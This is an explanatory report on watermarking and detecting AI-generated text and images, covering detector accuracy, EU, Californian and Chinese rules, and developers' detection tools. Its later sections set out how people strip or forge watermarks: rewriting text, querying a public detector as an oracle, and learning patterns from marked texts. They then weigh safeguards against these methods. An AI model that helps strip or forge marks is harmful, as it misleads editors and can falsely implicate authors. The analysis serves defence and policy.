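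Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text in 2024 on three small models, with human-written answers as the unmarked texts. They found that it detected more marked texts than the best earlier method of its type when the texts were the same length, especially where the model had little choice of words. Their live test on Gemini users measured only whether people liked the answers, so it offers no evidence about detection.

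Nemecek and colleagues also had both models attempt 364 programming problems, ten times each. On code, the detector was barely better than guessing. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, it would have scored the watermarked one higher only 55 to 57 per cent of the time. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The watermark had little effect on whether the programs worked. Gemma's test pass rate did not change, and Llama's fell by about 3 percentage points.

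These text results may understate what a developer's own detector can do. Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average of the values. Google has also released a detector that is trained on marked and unmarked text to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Dathathri and colleagues found that this trained version performs better, and used it for most of their experiments. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, excludes the trained version from its comparisons because it offers no controlled false positive rate and does not carry over well from one kind of text to another. A detector trained on chatty answers could therefore have an unknown error rate on legal letters. For a service whose answers may lead to someone losing a grade or a job, the weaker detector with a known error rate seems the better choice.

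Results may also be worse for the models people actually use. The models in both studies are small by the standards of 2026, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a mark. Dathathri and colleagues also found consistent performance across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite later evaluations in 11 languages that found differences.

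Outsiders cannot check any of this. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company had published how it calibrates its deployed text detector or how often the detector is wrong. If the editor of the regional newspaper gets a positive answer about the factory fire, only the developer that supplied the answer knows the detector's error rate.

### How often a positive answer is right

To work out how likely it is that a flagged text carries the mark, the editor needs to know the base rate, meaning the share of submitted texts that are marked, as well as the error rate.

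Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked ones, and people submit 10,000 texts. If 10 per cent of the texts are marked, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 marked texts and 90 of the 9,000 unmarked ones, so about 91 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 1 per cent are marked, it flags 90 of the 100 marked texts and 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones, so about 48 per cent of its flags are correct, although its error rates are the same.

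The same calculation with the measured rates gives:

| Detector | Positives that are right if 10% are marked | If 1% are marked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 91% | 48% |
| 39% detection, 1% false positives (200-token prose) | 81% | 28% |
| 99.72% detection, 0.1% false positives (photographs) | 99% | 91% |

When marked texts are rare, reducing false positives matters more than catching a few more marked texts. Gowal and colleagues therefore consider only how detectors perform at false positive rates far below 1 per cent.

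The editor can trust a positive answer more than these figures suggest. The editor has already noticed the smooth prose and failed to reach the sender, and so might put the chance that a particular developer's model was involved at one in two. A positive answer from the first detector in the table would raise that to about 99 per cent. If a company ran the same detector over every letter, review and job application it received, the base rate would be much lower and the company would wrongly accuse many more people. Detectors are therefore more useful for checking a text that someone already has reason to doubt than for scanning everything.

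The editor could lose part of this advantage by asking too many developers. If ten developers each run a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the errors are independent, a human-written text has almost a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one positive answer. Delbianco and colleagues warn that the stated error rates no longer apply when someone consults many detectors and acts on any positive. A tool that combines the detectors, as Knott and colleagues proposed, would need stricter thresholds to compensate.

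When used at a large scale, even very good detectors produce false alarms every day. Rijo reports that, by Google's count, people make a million SynthID checks a day. If nearly all of them concerned unmarked files, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. Google acknowledges in its guidance for the site that, in very rare cases, the detector can respond to content that never had a watermark.

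In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The phrase "made or edited" makes such disputes hard to resolve because it covers both invented scenes and retouched photographs of real ones.

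### What a positive answer proves

Delbianco and colleagues define what a correct positive result establishes as the presence of one provider's mark, made with a particular version of the system and a particular key. The result does not show who submitted the text, who edited it or who takes responsibility for it. In practice, it means only that the developer's system was involved at some point, perhaps just as an editor.

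Signed metadata has the same limit, even though its signature is much harder to doubt. Anthropic's credential records that Claude made or processed a file, and people also use Claude to convert files between formats. A genuine photograph of the factory fire could therefore carry a valid credential from an AI company after being converted. The editor would have to read what the credential records before drawing a conclusion.

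Even a log, which contains the actual words, may not show whether a chatbot composed the witness's account. If she had only asked it to correct her spelling, the log would still contain nearly the whole account as an output. The developer could tell the difference only if it had also kept her prompt.

A text watermark also doesn't protect against later changes. Someone could have a model write a report of a fire and then change "no one was hurt" to "nine people died". Almost all of the watermark would survive, and a detector would correctly report that the model was involved, even though the model never made the text's most important claim. Signed metadata on a file would reveal such a change.

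### What a negative answer leaves open

A negative result from a SynthID check doesn't rule out AI, including Google's own. Heavy compression and editing can weaken a mark until the detector misses it, and some developers don't use SynthID. Google's guidance for the detector website correctly says that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI. But *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for checks in the Gemini app, says that if the app finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image or video.

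For text, there are more innocent explanations. Anthropic mentions passages that are too short, text that someone has paraphrased, translated or mixed into other writing, and output from before a model supported marking. On some older Claude models, the mark may also be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice.

The lower the detection rate, the less a negative answer should change the editor's mind. Nemecek and colleagues measured a rate of 39 per cent for 200 tokens. If the editor again starts with a 50 per cent chance that the text is marked, then 500 of 1,000 such texts would be marked, and the detector would miss 305 of them. It would correctly clear 495 of the 500 unmarked ones. After a negative answer, the chance that the text carries the mark is therefore 305 in 800, or 38 per cent. That is lower than before, but still too high for the editor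 to print the account on the basis of this answer alone.

A negative result can be even less reliable if the detector was calibrated on unedited text. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a detector with thresholds set on unedited output, with the aim of missing no more than 10 per cent of marked texts. When they replaced 15 per cent of the tokens in marked texts, the detector missed between 80 and 99.8 per cent of those texts. Texts that reach an editor have often been edited already, so a detector's error rate on unedited output is a poor guide to how often it will miss them.

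They propose a third answer, "inconclusive", for texts whose scores would be ordinary with or without the mark. In a simulation with one token in ten replaced, and with thresholds set for texts edited that much, the detector confirmed the mark in 24 per cent of marked 200-token texts and returned "inconclusive" for about two thirds. At 3,200 tokens it confirmed the mark in 90 per cent. Google's open-source text detector can already return "uncertain", and the Gemini app sometimes explains that an image has too little detail to hold a mark or that an edit was probably too small to leave one. An editor who is told that a letter is too short to test knows to keep looking for the witness, but one who is told "not detected" could easily assume the letter is safe to print.

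## What detection must developers offer by law, and what have they released?

Until recently, developers that could detect their own systems' output were free to keep that ability to themselves, as OpenAI reportedly did with its text detector for two years. In August 2026, the EU and California began requiring developers to let outsiders check whether content came from their systems. Both sets of rules took effect in the same week, according to the US law firm Barnes & Thornburg. California's law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't help an editor check an emailed account of a factory fire. The EU's rules also cover text, but the code that spells out the details lets developers deny most of the public access to a text detector.

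### Article 50(2) and its dates

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the costs and the state of the art. Systems are exempt if they merely assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. The exemption would cover a model that only corrected the commas in a witness's account, but not one that wrote the account from a few notes.

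The word "detectable" does not specify who must be able to detect the marks. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reads the article together with Article 50(5), under which the people concerned must get the information in a clear form, at the latest when they first encounter the content. Its signatories therefore commit to providing a detector as well as a mark, and cannot argue that detection by their own engineers is enough.

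Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The paragraph granting this extension refers to systems rather than models, and it does not settle whether ChatGPT, available since 2022, becomes a new system when OpenAI puts a new model in it. If adding a new model does not create a new system, a developer could have left that model's text unmarked until December.

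Anthropic did not rely on that reading. It promised to mark the output of every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August from launch, and has been adding marks to older models. It now lists 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3, released in 2024. Six older models have marks that are unreliable under some settings, and whether they comply depends on how strictly "technically feasible" is interpreted.

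OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October. It planned to start using the watermark in the EU within weeks, which would have been during the transition period (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Southern reported that text from products other firms build on OpenAI's models has no watermark unless the firm opts in.

The law allows this, because Article 50(2) puts the duty on whoever provides the finished system, which is often the customer. The Code only encourages model developers to build the watermark into the model. Anthropic does so, even for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's approach seems better for outsiders, since a small start-up may not know that it has to opt in.

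A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules against companies that develop both a model and the system built on it. The July regulation lets the Office's officials enter business premises, order access to AI systems and fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day.

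### Who has signed the Code

The Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply with the law. Any other provider has to prove that its own measures are adequate, and may have to do so separately to the authorities of several countries. However, the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

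The European Commission reports that 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small firms and Barcelona's provincial council. Meta's image generator appeared to leave out Content Credentials in March, but the company has now committed to putting digitally signed metadata in every image file its systems generate. xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. They still have to obey Article 50(2) if they offer their systems in the EU, but outsiders cannot assume that their detectors will follow the Code.

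Google announced its decision to sign the Code in Massin (2026), *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, which presents the signature as a continuation of its work on Content Credentials and SynthID. The Code covers only part of Article 50. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that it does not cover the duty to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system. Companies have to turn to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) for that duty. The guidelines are not binding but will be the main interpretation of the article.

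### Who may use a detector under the Code

Signatories can offer detection by publishing a specification from which anyone can build a checker, supplying a program that people run on their own computers, or running a cloud service that other software can query. A specification suits signed metadata. For watermarks, most developers will probably prefer a cloud service because it keeps the secret key on their own servers.

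The Code requires a detection mechanism for each kind of mark a system uses. Systems generally have to use two kinds, signed metadata and a watermark, for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. A developer therefore can't meet its commitment by offering only a metadata reader, which would find nothing in a picture that had passed through X.

Detection has to be free. The only exception is for signatories with fewer than a million monthly users, which may charge a reasonable fee to people who send large numbers of requests if the service is costly to run. Even these signatories must give free and unlimited checks to:

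- regulators and law enforcement
- media organisations and fact-checkers
- trusted flaggers, which are bodies whose reports of illegal content online platforms have to handle first
- independent researchers, and educational and research institutions
- civil society organisations.

Everyone else gets free checks, but no set number is guaranteed. The Code encourages signatories to limit the rate of queries to protect against attacks.

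If the general public may see a system's output, the public must be able to use its detector. The exception is for closed settings. For example, if a system drafts notes for the staff of one hospital, and safeguards keep the notes inside the building, the detector only has to be available to those staff. The exception no longer applies if the notes become letters to patients.

The exception most relevant to the editor covers free-form text, such as the emailed account. Developers must watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens, but they may limit access to the detector to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". The stated reason is that text watermarks are less reliable and may give misleading results. The bodies listed above count as experts, and a signatory must give them access once it has checked their identity. The list is not closed, so a signatory could also admit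 a law firm or a publisher of novels. It does not have to admit a private person who has received a suspicious letter.

The witness's account could therefore fall under two different rules. If the witness had attached a Word file with a Content Credential, anyone could check it, but once somebody copies the words into an email, only a verified user can check for the watermark.

The editor has a right to access because they work for a newspaper. But the Code sets no deadline for handling an application, and it does not require one developer to accept another's check of the newspaper's identity. An editor who first applies on the evening the account arrives is unlikely to get an answer before the paper goes to print. News organisations would do better to apply to every large developer in advance, though a small newspaper may not know that it can.

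The restriction is supposed to last only until better text detectors become the state of the art. The Code sets no accuracy threshold at which a developer must open its detector to everyone, and the developers who benefit from the restriction also run most of the tests that could end it.

### What happens to the text, and to the answer

A newspaper that uses a technology company's detector to check a written account gives that company an unpublished story, possibly including the names of its sources. The Code therefore requires signatories to delete uploads immediately after the check and keep no word-for-word copy. They may use the content only to look for marks and for a few other purposes, such as preventing abuse, and may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time. The Code also encourages tools that need only a derivative of the content that doesn't reveal its meaning. Such a tool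 would be hard to build for text watermarks, because the detector needs the actual words.

If the developer deletes the text, it can't later confirm what its detector found. The Code therefore lets the user download a signed result, which must include at least a hash of the submitted content, the time and the identity of the detector. A school that accuses a student of submitting a generated essay could keep this file, and the student could compute the essay's hash to confirm that the school had checked the same text. The school must keep the exact version it checked, or the hashes will not match.

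The answer must also show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, which is useful because a valid signature is stronger evidence than a watermark. Signatories may add forensic detection, but the Code describes it as not mature enough to meet the law's requirements on its own. The Code also lets signatories restrict forensic results to experts.

Signatories have to measure their error rates on content of different lengths and kinds. But the Code sets no maximum rate and, in a serious omission, does not require them to publish the figures. Authorities can demand the documentation, but the editor can see it only if the developer chooses to release it.

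Under the Code, marks and detectors should withstand ordinary changes such as paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. Anthropic's text watermark may not survive paraphrasing or translation, but that would not necessarily breach the Code, because this requirement too applies only as far as is technically feasible.

Developers replace their systems often, and a detector built for last year's watermark may not work on this year's. The Code allows a signatory to retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises older marked content. A signatory that closes must give its detector to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. These authorities could still check old content, but the public and the press would have no right to do so.

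### Asking one detector instead of ten

A detector is much less useful if the editor has to guess which company's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of four ways:

1. **A standard way to send queries.** Each detector accepts requests in the same format, so a single tool can pass a file to several of them and interpret the replies.
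2. **A signpost.** The content contains a second mark that anyone can read and that names the detector to use.
3. **A shared detector.** A group of signatories runs one service for all their marks, which any other signatory can join.
4. **Something equivalent.** The alternative has to connect the signatories' detectors about as well as the first three.

A signpost would give the editor the most accurate results of these options if it survived, because the tool would query only one detector. A standard query format makes it easier to query every detector, but each one adds its own false alarms.

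Anyone who can read a signpost can probably find a way to remove it. The Code requires safeguards against misuse, and the signpost must not weaken other watermarks in the same content. Signposts are also harder to put in plain text, which has no metadata to hold them. A developer would need a second watermark with a public key, and the two watermarks would have to share the same limited choice of words.

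None of the four options avoids the restriction on text. A tool that sends a query to ten text detectors still needs permission from each of the ten developers. A shared detector could check a newspaper's identity once for all participating developers, which may be a stronger reason to build one than technical convenience.

### California's free public tool

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) became law in 2024, and a second law, AB 853, moved its starting date from January to August 2026. The act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. Smaller companies have no duty under the act. The EU's Code uses the same threshold to determine which companies lose the right to charge heavy users.

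Covered companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as feasible. Companies must also offer a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered a piece of content.

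The requirements for this tool are more specific than the Code's. Users must be able to upload a file or enter a web address, and other software must be able to use the tool through an API. The tool must show any information it finds about the system that made the content, but leave out anything that could identify the person who used that system. For example, a photographer's name in the metadata of an edited picture should not appear in the result.

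California requires the tool to be open to everyone, so journalists and researchers get no special status. A company may impose "reasonable limitations" on access to prevent or respond to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its AI system. The word "demonstrable" suggests that a general worry about attackers would not be enough. The Code also permits companies to restrict a detector because its results are unreliable. California's law has no equivalent provision, perhaps because it doesn't cover text, where reliability is the worst problem.

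The company may not collect or retain personal information from people who use the tool, except the contact details of those who send feedback and agree to hear back. It may keep submitted content only as long as it needs to comply with the law.

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated a missing detection tool as one violation a day, a company without one for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Under the EU's 3 per cent rule, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. A large developer therefore has far more to lose from an EU fine, though a California court could also order it to comply. AB 853 adds duties for large online platforms and for websites that host models from January 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

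### China's labels

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the European and Californian ones. They require a visible or audible label, such as a notice at the start of a text or in the corner of a picture. They also require a note in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

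China does not require providers to offer the public a detector. A mandatory national standard sets the format of the metadata, so any program that follows the standard can read it, much as under the first of the Code's three forms. Online platforms are responsible for most of the checking. They must look for the metadata in uploaded files and add a notice when they find it. If there is no metadata but the platform detects traces of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. Readers in China therefore depend mainly on platforms, whereas those in the EU or California can check content directly with the developer's tool.

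A user in China can also ask for a version without the visible label. The provider may supply it if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The authorities can use this record to trace a misleading picture to the person who requested it. A newspaper that received the picture by email would have to rely on the metadata, if it is still there.

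### What the developers have released

Most of the tools in this table opened in 2026.

| Tool | Media | Who may use it | Whose marks it finds | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Watermark detected or not, with marked segments shown |
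| OpenAI's verification page and API | Images, audio | The public and developers | OpenAI | Signals found, or no conclusion |
| Claude Content Checker | Files with Content Credentials, such as PNG and JPEG images | Anyone, free of charge | Anthropic | Whether the file has a credential issued by Claude |
| Anthropic's text detector | Text | Approved organisations | Anthropic | Whether the text has a supported mark |

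Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). For more than a year before that, only selected testers could use it, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. People could already check for Google's own marks in Gemini, so the public had a tool when the European and Californian rules began to apply in August. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Search and Chrome also offer this check.

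The new site is the closest so far to the shared detector the Code describes, since it reads the marks of several companies, while OpenAI's page detects SynthID only in OpenAI's own content. But under the Code, a shared detector should be open to any signatory that wishes to join. Google runs the new site and makes SynthID, and three of its partners, Nvidia, Kakao and Apple, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. If a small European image company could join only by adopting SynthID on Google's terms, the site would do little to help people detect the company's own watermark.

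The site's login requirement is a bigger problem. When Simons asked whether people could check a file without logging in, Google replied that they need an account with one of the three companies. In the EU, Google could probably defend this as a way to prevent abuse, which the Code accepts as a reason for processing some personal data. Its position looks weaker in California, where the law allows reasonable limits on access for security reasons but has no security exception to its ban on collecting users' personal information. Google might argue that another of its tools meets the law, but that tool would also have to comply with the ban.

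OpenAI previewed its verification page in May 2026, for images only. On 31 July, two days before the Californian law took effect, it added audio files and an API for developers. Both additions match what the law requires, though OpenAI presented them as a way to build provenance checks into other companies' work. The announcement does not mention checking video, which California also requires of any covered company whose system generates video.

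Anthropic's file checker is free and open to all. But according to the company's description, the files carry only a Content Credential, and the watermark is for text. Anthropic therefore seems not to meet the Code's requirement of two kinds of mark for images, unless it can show that an exception applies. Content Credentials are also easily lost, so the company would struggle to argue in California that they are extraordinarily difficult to remove.

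For text, Anthropic follows the Code closely. Its list of eligible organisations is almost the same as the Code's, and it says it plans to widen access over time. It also admits some businesses that need to check Claude's output to meet their own legal duties. But the detector is still in what the company calls a "private preview", and organisations must request access through a form. Neither Anthropic's description of its detectors nor OpenAI's announcement of its verification page mentions the signed result that the Code requires.

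OpenAI says it will give researchers access to its text detector first, but the Code does not provide for such a stage. Since the transition period ended on 2 December, newspapers, fact-checkers and regulators have had the same claim to access as researchers. If OpenAI still admits only researchers, it falls short of a code it has signed, and the regional editor can't find out whether ChatGPT wrote the account.

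Some companies also sell or lend detection to professionals. Nvidia has built a service for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators that looks for synthetic video. EBU Spotlight, a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, reports that the public can try only a demonstration. Such a private service is useful to a large broadcaster, but it does not replace the public detector that the law requires from the company whose system made the video.

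OpenAI published the accuracy of its text detector, though the Code leaves that decision to each company. Rijo reports that the detector caught about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but only 17 per cent when OpenAI changed a quarter of the words. The 80 per cent figure is about twice the rate Nemecek and colleagues measured for the open-source version of SynthID-Text at the same length, though on different models and texts.

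These figures make it possible to test the Code's reason for keeping text detectors from the public. Suppose again that the editor thinks there is an even chance that ChatGPT wrote the account, and that the false positive rate really is 1 per cent. The chance that the account has the mark then changes as follows:

| State of the text | After a positive answer | After a negative answer |
|---|---|---|
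| Unedited | 99% | 17% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 94% | 46% |

A positive answer remains strong evidence even after heavy editing, but a negative answer on an edited text is almost no evidence either way, so most of the risk of being misled comes from negative answers. OpenAI's image checker avoids this risk by reporting a mark when it finds one and otherwise offering no conclusion, and a public text detector could do the same.

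This would not help a teacher who runs every essay in a school through the detector, because most of the positive results could be wrong if few essays had the mark. But the present rules already allow such a teacher to do this, since the Code counts schools among the verified experts. Unreliability is therefore a good reason to explain results carefully and discourage mass checks, but a weak reason to refuse a private person who has a single suspicious letter. Developers have a better argument, which is that people might use an open detector to learn how to remove the mark.

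## What does a public detector cost in security, and how can the cost be limited?

Anyone trying to remove or forge a mark can check each attempt against a public detector and keep adjusting until one works. If the detector were closed, they would have to guess, and would learn that an attempt had failed only when a school or a newspaper ran its own check.

How much a detector's answer reveals to an adversary depends on its form. A yes or no shows only which side of the threshold a text is on, and most small edits leave it on the same side. A numerical score changes slightly with almost every edit, so the adversary learns whether the edit helped and by how much. A detector that points out which parts of a file carry the mark, as Google's does for video and audio, also reveals more than a single yes or no.

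*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, describes an early case in which the Secure Digital Music Initiative let outsiders submit recordings to a detector that imitated the one inside a digital music player. The outsiders had no description of the marking method and no unmarked originals for comparison. Even so, researchers reported in 2001 that the detector's answers often gave people enough information to evade it.

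### How much an attacker gains

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, compared attackers who had a text detector with attackers who had none. The researchers, from Meta and the University of Maryland, used texts of a few hundred tokens that they had marked themselves. They found that:

- A detector that shows its full scores makes removal by rewriting almost certain, and lets forgery succeed in up to 79 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 1 per cent without a detector.
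- Much removal needs no detector, since plain rewriting removed the mark from 82 per cent of texts when the watermark worked like Meta's TextSeal.
- A yes-or-no detector raised that figure to 93 per cent and left forgery at about 1 per cent or less.

Closing a detector to the public therefore protects a text watermark only partly, by leaving evaders uncertain whether they have removed it. Rewriting failed to remove the watermark from 18 texts in every 100, and an evader without a detector cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. According to Nemecek and colleagues, one tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than ten thousand bookmarks on a software-sharing site within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. With a public detector, its users could have quickly checked whether it worked, and anyone whose text still carried the watermark could have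 tried again or withheld the text.

These results are for text, and images may be different. Google's image watermark survives nearly all ordinary handling, such as cropping and compression, so an attacker trying to remove it may have more to gain from a detector's answers. Ordinary handling is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, and the evidence is thin. But if the difference is real, the EU's rules are backwards for security. They require public detectors for images, where the answers may help attackers most, and let developers restrict detectors for text, where attackers can already do most of the damage to a watermark by simply rewriting.

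### Forged marks

After a successful removal, the editor of the regional newspaper is roughly as well off as they would be without a detector. A successful forgery is worse for the editor, because the detector then gives a positive result that they have good reason to trust.

Suppose the witness to the factory fire really saw it and wrote her own account. If the factory's owner circulates a copy with a forged mark, anyone who checks that copy will wrongly conclude that a model was involved. The same could be done to a leaked memo or an employee's complaint. Forgery can also harm developers. Milis and colleagues mention forgers who insert a name into a defamatory sentence so that a developer gets the blame, or who fabricate evidence that a text complies with marking rules.

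Forgery also makes a positive result weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a positive result raised the editor's estimate from an even chance to about 99 per cent. If half of the human-written texts in disputes of this kind carried forged marks, the same result would raise it only to 64 per cent. Few people have a reason to forge a mark on an ordinary letter, but the motive is much stronger in a dispute over a fire that killed someone.

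Some forgery needs no detector either. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) edited watermarked sentences to make them inaccurate, and the detector still found the watermark in 94 per cent of them. They consider this unavoidable for any watermark that survives editing, because the detector cannot distinguish honest edits from malicious ones. They conclude that such a watermark is unsuitable as the only proof that content is authentic.

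Other forgers try to learn the watermark's pattern from a large collection of marked texts. A developer can make this harder by having the mark on each token depend on more of the tokens before it. Milis and colleagues found that such methods forged most texts when the mark depended on the previous two tokens, but at most 3 per cent when it depended on three. The published version of SynthID-Text uses four. However, ordinary editing damages the mark more when it depends on more tokens.

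An open detector has its largest effect on a third kind of forgery, in which someone adds a mark to a text that never had one. In Milis and colleagues' tests, this almost never worked without access to a detector, but it often worked when the detector gave full scores. The researchers conclude that developers should not release a fully transparent detector.

### A worked trade-off

A public detector may catch fewer evaders, but more people can use it. The following figures are invented to show how these two effects compare.

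Suppose people check 10,000 marked items, 5 per cent of which were made by evaders, who try to remove the mark. The detector catches 95 per cent of the other items. It catches half of the evaders' items if it is closed and none if it is open.

| | Closed detector | Open detector |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's items caught, out of 9,500 | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Evaders' items caught, out of 500 | 250 | 0 |
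| Total | 9,275 | 9,025 |

Making the detector public reduces the number of items caught in every 10,000 checks from 9,275 to 9,025. If people then run about 3 per cent more checks, they catch as many items as before (9,275 / 9,025 ≈ 1.028).

This calculation weights every catch equally. If an evader's item does 50 times as much harm as any other, the 250 items from evaders count as 12,500. The closed detector's total then rises to 21,525 while the open detector's stays at 9,025, and checks have to rise about 2.4-fold to make up the difference.

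Which of these results applies depends on what people use the detector for. Detecting generated essays at a school is close to the first case, because a student who disguises one does about as much harm as a student who doesn't. Detecting a campaign that poses as hundreds of local residents is closer to the second.

The assumption that a closed detector catches half of the evaders' items is generous for text. In Milis and colleagues' rewriting test it would have caught 18 per cent. The required number of checks, as a multiple of the present number, then falls:

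| Evaders' items a closed detector catches | Equal harm | Evaders' items do 50 times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| 18% | 1.01 | 1.5 |

Only approved organisations can currently use Anthropic's text detector, so opening it to everyone could easily raise the number of checks by half. But all checks have equal value in the model, and a curious reader's check is probably worth less than a fact-checker's, since the fact-checker has chosen a text that matters and will publish the result.

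The model also leaves out forgery, which could make even a small number of open queries harmful, and false positives, although more checks on human-written texts mean more false accusations. It assumes that opening the detector leads no one to start evading. If the evaders' share doubled to 10 per cent, checks would have to rise by about 8 per cent in the equal-harm case, not 3. But the model can also overstate the harm of opening the detector, because it assumes that an open detector has no safeguards and catches no evaders.

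### Limiting what each answer gives away

The simplest safeguard is for the detector to answer only yes or no. On Milis and colleagues' figures, this removes nearly all of the help that a detector gives to forgers, though not all of the help it gives to people removing marks. It also withholds the score from people who could have used it, such as a statistician testing the detector, an expert witness, or an editor whose letter fell just short of the threshold. A third answer, "inconclusive", would help the editor but weaken security modestly, since it shows an adversary one more boundary.

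A developer can give some users more detailed detection results than others. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* encourages this, though mainly to avoid confusing the public. Milis and colleagues suggest that trusted partners, such as platforms, regulators and plagiarism services, could use a fuller detector than everyone else.

If a service does publish scores, it can add noise to them. These small random errors hide the effect of each change an adversary makes to a text. If the noise were new for every query, an adversary could submit the same text many times and average the scores to remove it. Pang and colleagues therefore compute the noise from the text itself, so the same text always gets the same score. They found this effective against forgery.

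Milis and colleagues mention, but have not tested, a related idea for yes-or-no detectors. The service would answer at random when a score is close to the threshold. This would make the threshold harder to find, but texts that score near it are often short or edited, and an editor is likely to have such texts. A random "yes" could also lead to an accusation against someone. "Inconclusive" seems a fairer answer for these texts.

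### Limiting who can ask, and how often

A rate limit caps the number of checks a user can make, for example at 20 a day. It does little to stop people from removing a mark by rewriting the text, because they need only a handful of queries per text, and a limit strict enough to stop them could also block honest editors. It does more against forgery. If a detector's false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, a forger relying on luck needs 1,000 queries on average to find one unmarked text that it flags, which takes 50 days with one account.

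With 50 accounts, it takes one day. A rate limit is therefore only as effective as the barrier to opening more accounts, and email addresses are free. A developer could ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document, but some honest users can't or won't provide these. For the tools that California requires, the state's ban on collecting users' personal information would also be an obstacle.

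Rate limits also shut out people with a good reason to run many checks. A researcher testing a detector on 10,000 human-written texts would need 500 days. A newspaper that receives several hundred letters before an election would have to choose which to check.

Verified access makes additional accounts much harder to get, and a verified organisation has a reputation to lose if it misuses the detector. Anthropic uses this approach for its text detector. A developer can close an approved organisation's account if it finds that the organisation is helping people evade detection.

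Limiting access to the detector disadvantages private individuals, including those harmed by a positive result. A school with access could accuse a student who has none. The signed result that the Code requires would not let her test an earlier draft or some of her older essays to see whether the detector tends to flag her writing. Nemecek and colleagues make the similar, more general complaint that a person whose text a detector wrongly attributes to a model can challenge the finding only through the company that produced it.

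If the developer's terms allowed it, fact-checkers, libraries or consumer groups could run checks for people who have no access to the detector, such as a patient with a doubtful letter from a doctor. These intermediaries would need to refuse anyone who kept submitting slightly different versions of the same text.

Verified access can also leak to people who were not verified. Schools qualify for it, and their students include some of the people most interested in removing a mark. If a school's plagiarism software used the detector and let students preview their results before handing in an essay, each student could use it as a verification oracle, editing the essay until the detector no longer found the mark.

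### Logs of what people ask

An attacker submits many versions of nearly the same text, and their scores move towards the detector's threshold. A developer that kept users' submissions could look for this pattern and block the accounts behind it, without limiting users who check different texts.

But the Code protects users' privacy by telling signatories to delete submissions immediately and keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs.

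A traffic log can't distinguish an attacker who makes 300 checks in an hour from a newsroom that does the same on a busy evening. Keeping a hash of each text wouldn't help much, because every version would have a different hash. A fingerprint that survives small changes would expose the attacker, but it would also reveal something about the text, and it is unclear under the Code whether a developer may keep it as "minimal data". Keeping fingerprints for a short period, perhaps a day, would be enough to catch someone testing versions quickly, though a patient attacker could wait until they were deleted.

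Even a log that leaves out the content people check can be sensitive. If an employer learned that a newspaper had checked a document an hour after an employee copied it, the employer might be able to identify the source. The log is safest if the company keeps it separate from users' names and deletes it soon.

### Tests that expose forged marks

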